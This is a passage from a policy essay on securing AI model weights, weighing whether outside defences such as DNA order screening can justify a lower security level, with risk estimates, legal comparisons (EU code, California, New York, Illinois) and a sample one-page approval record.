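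For weight security this matters a great deal, because theft defeats every part of the package except the screening.

The survey's numbers are consistent with very different estimates of how much DNA screening reduces the risk. If screening and the model safeguards work independently, and screening removes 80% of the increase in risk, the safeguards would have to remove about 47% of the rest to bring the total down to 0.4%. If screening removes only 30%, they would have to remove about 85% of the rest. If a theft removed the model safeguards, the risk would be about 0.49% in the first case and 0.97% in the second. These figures simplify by treating the medians as one person's forecasts, but they show that the 0.4% is weak evidence of how well screening would limit the risk after a theft.

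The survey also measured the risk from everyone in a world where AI can give this help, whereas *h* is the extra risk once one criminal group has one stolen copy. A developer could use it to check whether its own estimates are wildly wrong, but can't copy the survey's percentages into the formula.

### The objection that the precision is false

A figure such as 0.106% comes from multiplying guesses, although it looks like a measurement. If each of three inputs could be three times too high or too low, their product could be 27 times too high or too low.

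Published estimates are at least this uncertain. Righetti estimated the yearly chance that an individual or very small group would cause an epidemic. His model multiplies several factors, including how many people have the skill, how many would try and how many the authorities would catch or stop. His central estimate was 0.15% today, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI could coach people through both laboratory work and attack planning, his central estimate rose to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%.

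Forecasters differ just as much from each other. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower and a quarter were 1% or higher, a 200-fold gap.

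The forecasts that could be checked have also been wrong, in both directions. Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI wouldn't match the best team of virologists on a written test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already had by April 2025. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 27% of novices with AI models to complete the core tasks in the Cambridge laboratory trial, but only 5% did. The virologists among them were furthest off, with a median of 40%.

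A company that wants to stay at SL3 can also get that answer from the formula by assuming that states will almost never misuse its model, and then present it as a finding. If it argued for SL3 in words, it would have to defend that assumption more openly.

But a developer that chooses SL3 without a calculation still makes assumptions about how often states steal models and what they do with them. The formula at least makes those assumptions visible, so that others can object to them. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They also advise caution whenever the conclusion depends heavily on the model's details.

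Some conclusions don't depend on the exact percentages. For example, if misuse by states is the largest part of the risk, DNA screening can't remove most of it. Ratios may also be more reliable than totals. Righetti's central estimate rose almost sevenfold when he assumed that AI could coach attackers, and the medians from the six experts and five forecasters who reviewed his work rose sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%. However, the reviewers had seen his estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

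Numerical estimates also make it easier to revise a judgement for a stated reason. When 65 of Parry and colleagues' forecasters learned the result of the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that novices with models did five times as well as those without. A developer could similarly record, before a test, which results would lead it to raise its security level.

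The objection is right about single figures, so a developer should give a range for each input and grant a discount only if SL3 stays acceptable across the plausible part of every range. Assuming the worst about every input would go too far. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates can "cry wolf" and burden companies for no good reason. But in the worked case, the plausible ranges rule out moving from SL4 to SL3 as a fair exchange for screening. The exchange fails if screening blocks 72% of attempts instead of 80%, or if even 1 in 10,000 thefts by states leads to a catastrophe caused by the state. A developer who still wanted to argue for SL3 would do best to start with what states could do with the model, because a more exact estimate of how many attempts DNA screening blocks wouldn't settle the question.

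## When an outside defence may be relied on, and when to stop

Before a developer lowers its security level based on a figure such as "screening blocks 80% of attempts", it has to show an outsider that the screening exists and works. It may use such a figure only if the defence meets four conditions. A defence that fails any of them should not lower the security level at all, because each condition guards against a failure that the others could miss.

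### Four conditions and the failures they catch

An outside defence has to be in force before a developer relies on it. A developer that lowered its security on the day the White House published its DNA screening policy would spend eleven months relying on checks that many suppliers didn't yet have to make.

Someone independent of both the developer and the people who run the defence has to test it. DNA suppliers' own assurances, for example, wouldn't have revealed the poor checks that outside testers reported in 2025. The tester also needs the model without its refusals. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already calls for companies to give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. Those evaluators test the model itself, but a similar arrangement could let an official tester use the model to test DNA screening.

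The defence also has to cover the places a thief could use. The overall figure can be high even if a few small DNA firms don't screen, so a developer should also ask for test results from the weakest places a thief could plausibly reach.

Lastly, a regulator, trade association or other organisation has to be responsible for checking that the defence still works and reporting when it fails. A developer can learn from the news that Congress has let a law expire, but it might keep relying on a supplier for years after that supplier quietly stops checking its customers to save money. A regulator could inspect suppliers, or a trade association could test its members. Whichever organisation is responsible needs a duty to report failures within a fixed time, since one that has promoted a defence has some reason to keep quiet when it stops working.

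### Defences can lapse faster than developers can build security

A defence that meets all four conditions can still end, sometimes quickly. The Biden administration's 2025 rule on chip exports lasted about four months.

High security takes years to build. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on the slowest parts, such as constructing secure buildings, buying hardware and setting up staff vetting, and warns that companies can't add them at short notice. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, so an AI company has to ask for them while the chips are still being designed. The standard's task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme with the same goal. He argues that if American security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still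 be years away from managing it.

Suppose a developer that would otherwise need SL5 stays at SL4 because the government keeps large stocks of masks and vaccines, which save lives whoever the attacker is. At SL4, states have a 5% chance of stealing the model each year, as in the earlier worked case. After four years, a new government gives three months' notice that it will stop paying for the stocks.

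If the developer starts building then and needs three years, it will spend 33 months at SL4 without the defence. The chance of a theft in that time is 1 − 0.95^2.75, or about 13%. If it had already prepared the buildings and equipment and needed only six months to switch over, it would spend three months without the defence, and the chance would be about 1.3%. But in both cases there was already a 19% chance that a state had stolen the model during the first four years, and withdrawing the discount has no effect on any copy already stolen.

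The developer should therefore compare the notice it would get of a lapse in the outside defence with the time it needs to restore the higher security level. If the notice is shorter, the developer should keep the higher level ready or refuse the discount. It also has to allow for a lapse when it first grants the discount, because an expiry date doesn't protect weights that have already been stolen.

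### Building early or risking late construction

Building early is expensive. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks they are unlikely to exist without government support.

Working in them would also slow research. Under the SL5 standard, the whole network is cut off from the outside world, and the systems that handle the weights sit in a further closed-off area inside it. Researchers can't write and run code interactively in that area, because staff must test and sign all code before it goes in. Each such area occupies a single site, and large transfers between sites travel on encrypted disks or similar media. According to the standard, training one model across several sites may be infeasible under this rule. In the 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said that dividing up information as strictly as most American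 government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also listed as an open question whether companies could keep running models at SL5 at all.

A company that waits avoids these costs for now. But if its model turns out to need SL5, the company will have to stop work on that model for years or carry on without the protection. Given how much a two-week pause hurt OpenAI, a pause of years seems unlikely to last, so the more realistic danger of building late is that the company carries on unprotected.

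The task force and Nevo both want companies to prepare for SL5 without putting it into effect yet. The task force wants a company to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo says that having this option doesn't in itself slow AI progress. He is probably right about researchers' daily work, but the preparation takes money and security engineers that could be used elsewhere. He also proposes small pilot sites that could run models but not do their main training. A company could move a model to one of these sites if it discovered only after training that the model was dangerous. A pilot site would limit the waste if SL5 is never needed, but it wouldn't give the company a safe place to train its next model.

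On balance, developers should start early on security measures that take years and can put off those that take months. This applies below SL5 too. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps some SL4 measures at the most advanced. If that is still roughly right, a discount from SL4 to SL3 would leave most labs' security where it is and give them a reason not to raise it. A company that had never reached SL4 couldn't get there quickly if the discount were withdrawn.

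### What the law requires

Neither the EU code nor the recent American state laws set a minimum security level for weights, but the EU code asks for a fuller justification than the state laws do. Companies can comply with the AI Act by following the code or in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

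A company that signs the code must say which attackers its security should stop, and must keep the risk from theft acceptable. It must report to the EU's AI Office why it thinks the risk is acceptable, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate those reasons. For its most capable models, it usually has to update this report at least every six months.

The code's commitment on security doesn't mention outside defences, but they could count indirectly. Companies have to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and the factors the code lists as affecting risk include the balance between attack and defence and the vulnerability of whatever the model might harm. A company could therefore argue that good DNA screening makes theft less dangerous, though it would have to add a safety margin.

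The code also has a large exemption. A company needn't meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights. The code doesn't require the public model to be better at each dangerous task, so a company might claim the exemption for a model that is worse overall but better at biology.

American state laws mostly require companies to describe their safety practices. Mayer Brown (2025) lists what California requires in a safety framework, including practices for securing unreleased weights. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describe much the same duty in New York and Illinois.

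| Rules | Start | Duty on weight security | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Enforcement from August 2026 | Name the attackers to stop and keep the risk from theft acceptable | AI Office receives the reasons; outside security reviews where the company lacks expertise |
| California | January 2026 | Publish practices for securing unreleased weights | No yearly audit |
| New York | January 2027 | The same, with yearly updates | Financial regulator can make and enforce rules |
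| Illinois | January 2028 | The same, with yearly reviews | Yearly independent audit |

A company could satisfy the state duties in the third column by describing SL2 security, and those duties don't stop it from citing an outside defence. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the governor's signature counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material", so a company could argue that DNA screening makes a risk immaterial.

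Illinois will require companies to comply with the frameworks they publish, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). If a company's framework lets outside defences justify weaker security for its weights only until a certain date, keeping the weaker security after that date would probably break the law. A written condition like this is therefore much easier to enforce than a general claim that society has good defences.

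The rules on reporting theft differ more. The EU code calls for a first report within five days of a company learning that someone has taken its weights. The Illinois text allows 72 hours, but requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign government stole a model and kept the theft secret, Illinois officials might never be told, and an auditor could renew a lower security requirement for weights that had already been stolen.

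### Who should decide and who should check

The developer knows its model best, but it shouldn't approve a lower security requirement for its own weights, because it keeps the savings while other people bear most of the risk. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government should treat the labs' security as its own national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

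An outside auditor can check that the evidence is real and up to date. The Illinois text bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a badly chosen discount could pass if it was well documented. Commercial auditors also can't attack a company the way a state would. Nevo wants American intelligence agencies to mount such attacks every quarter, using unknown software flaws and physical break-ins.

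A regulator should set the limit on risk, since most of the people a stolen model could harm have no say in the company's decisions. It can also demand information that DNA suppliers might refuse to give an AI company. However, governments can be too optimistic about their own defences, so the agency that runs a screening programme shouldn't also approve weaker security for model weights based on it.

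No American regulator clearly has this job. New York's financial regulator comes closest, with broad power to make rules under the state's new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that federal agencies should be able to set standards and hold companies to them.

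Tam's *United States* reports that at the end of November 2026, the federal accord with AI companies was voluntary and the bills that would require audits had not passed. Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer, and that the bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation. If Congress passed it, the Illinois audits might never start. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster than Congress.

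### A record for one capability

Before it lowers its security, the developer should put the whole argument on one page that an auditor can check line by line. The example below is for a model that helps small groups make a dangerous virus from synthetic DNA. It is set in an imagined January 2030 because in December 2026 screening isn't yet good enough, and the developer would have to write "none" on the discount line. The theft figures are the invented ones from the earlier worked case.

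The regulator in the example has set a limit of 0.15% a year. At SL2, the developer would exceed that limit if screening blocked less than about 44% of attempts. The discount ends at 60%, however, to leave a margin for errors in the other figures.

| Entry | Example, January 2030 |
|---|---|
| Harm path | Someone steals the weights, removes the refusals, orders DNA, makes the virus and releases it |
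| Thieves and users the defence constrains | Criminals, insiders and independent groups that receive a leaked copy |
| Thieves and users it doesn't constrain | States and the groups they supply |
| Defence counted | Legally required screening of DNA orders and customers |
| Defences not counted | Refusals, classifiers and account bans, because theft defeats them; difficulty of laboratory work, because the uplift estimate already includes it |
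| Evidence | Official test in October 2029, using the model without refusals: screening blocked 80% of attempts overall and 65% in the weakest country |
| Yearly risk | SL3 without screening: 0.13%. SL2 without screening: 0.182%. SL2 with screening: 0.124% |
| Discount | One level, from SL3 to SL2 |
| Other capabilities in the file | None needs more than SL2, and the total risk stays below 0.15% |
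| Owner of the defence | The regulator of DNA suppliers, which must report a failure within five days |
| Time to restore SL3 | Six months; the screening law can't end with less than a year's notice |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2030, unless a new test supports renewal |
| Events that cancel the discount | A test result below 60% anywhere; repeal of the law or loss of its funding; a missed report; a common new way to get DNA without a supplier; an upgrade that makes the model more capable; signs of theft |
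| Action on cancellation | Delete spare copies of the weights within a week, begin restoring SL3, hold back stronger models until it is ready, and warn the regulator if a stolen copy may exist |
| Approval | Developer, outside auditor and AI regulator |
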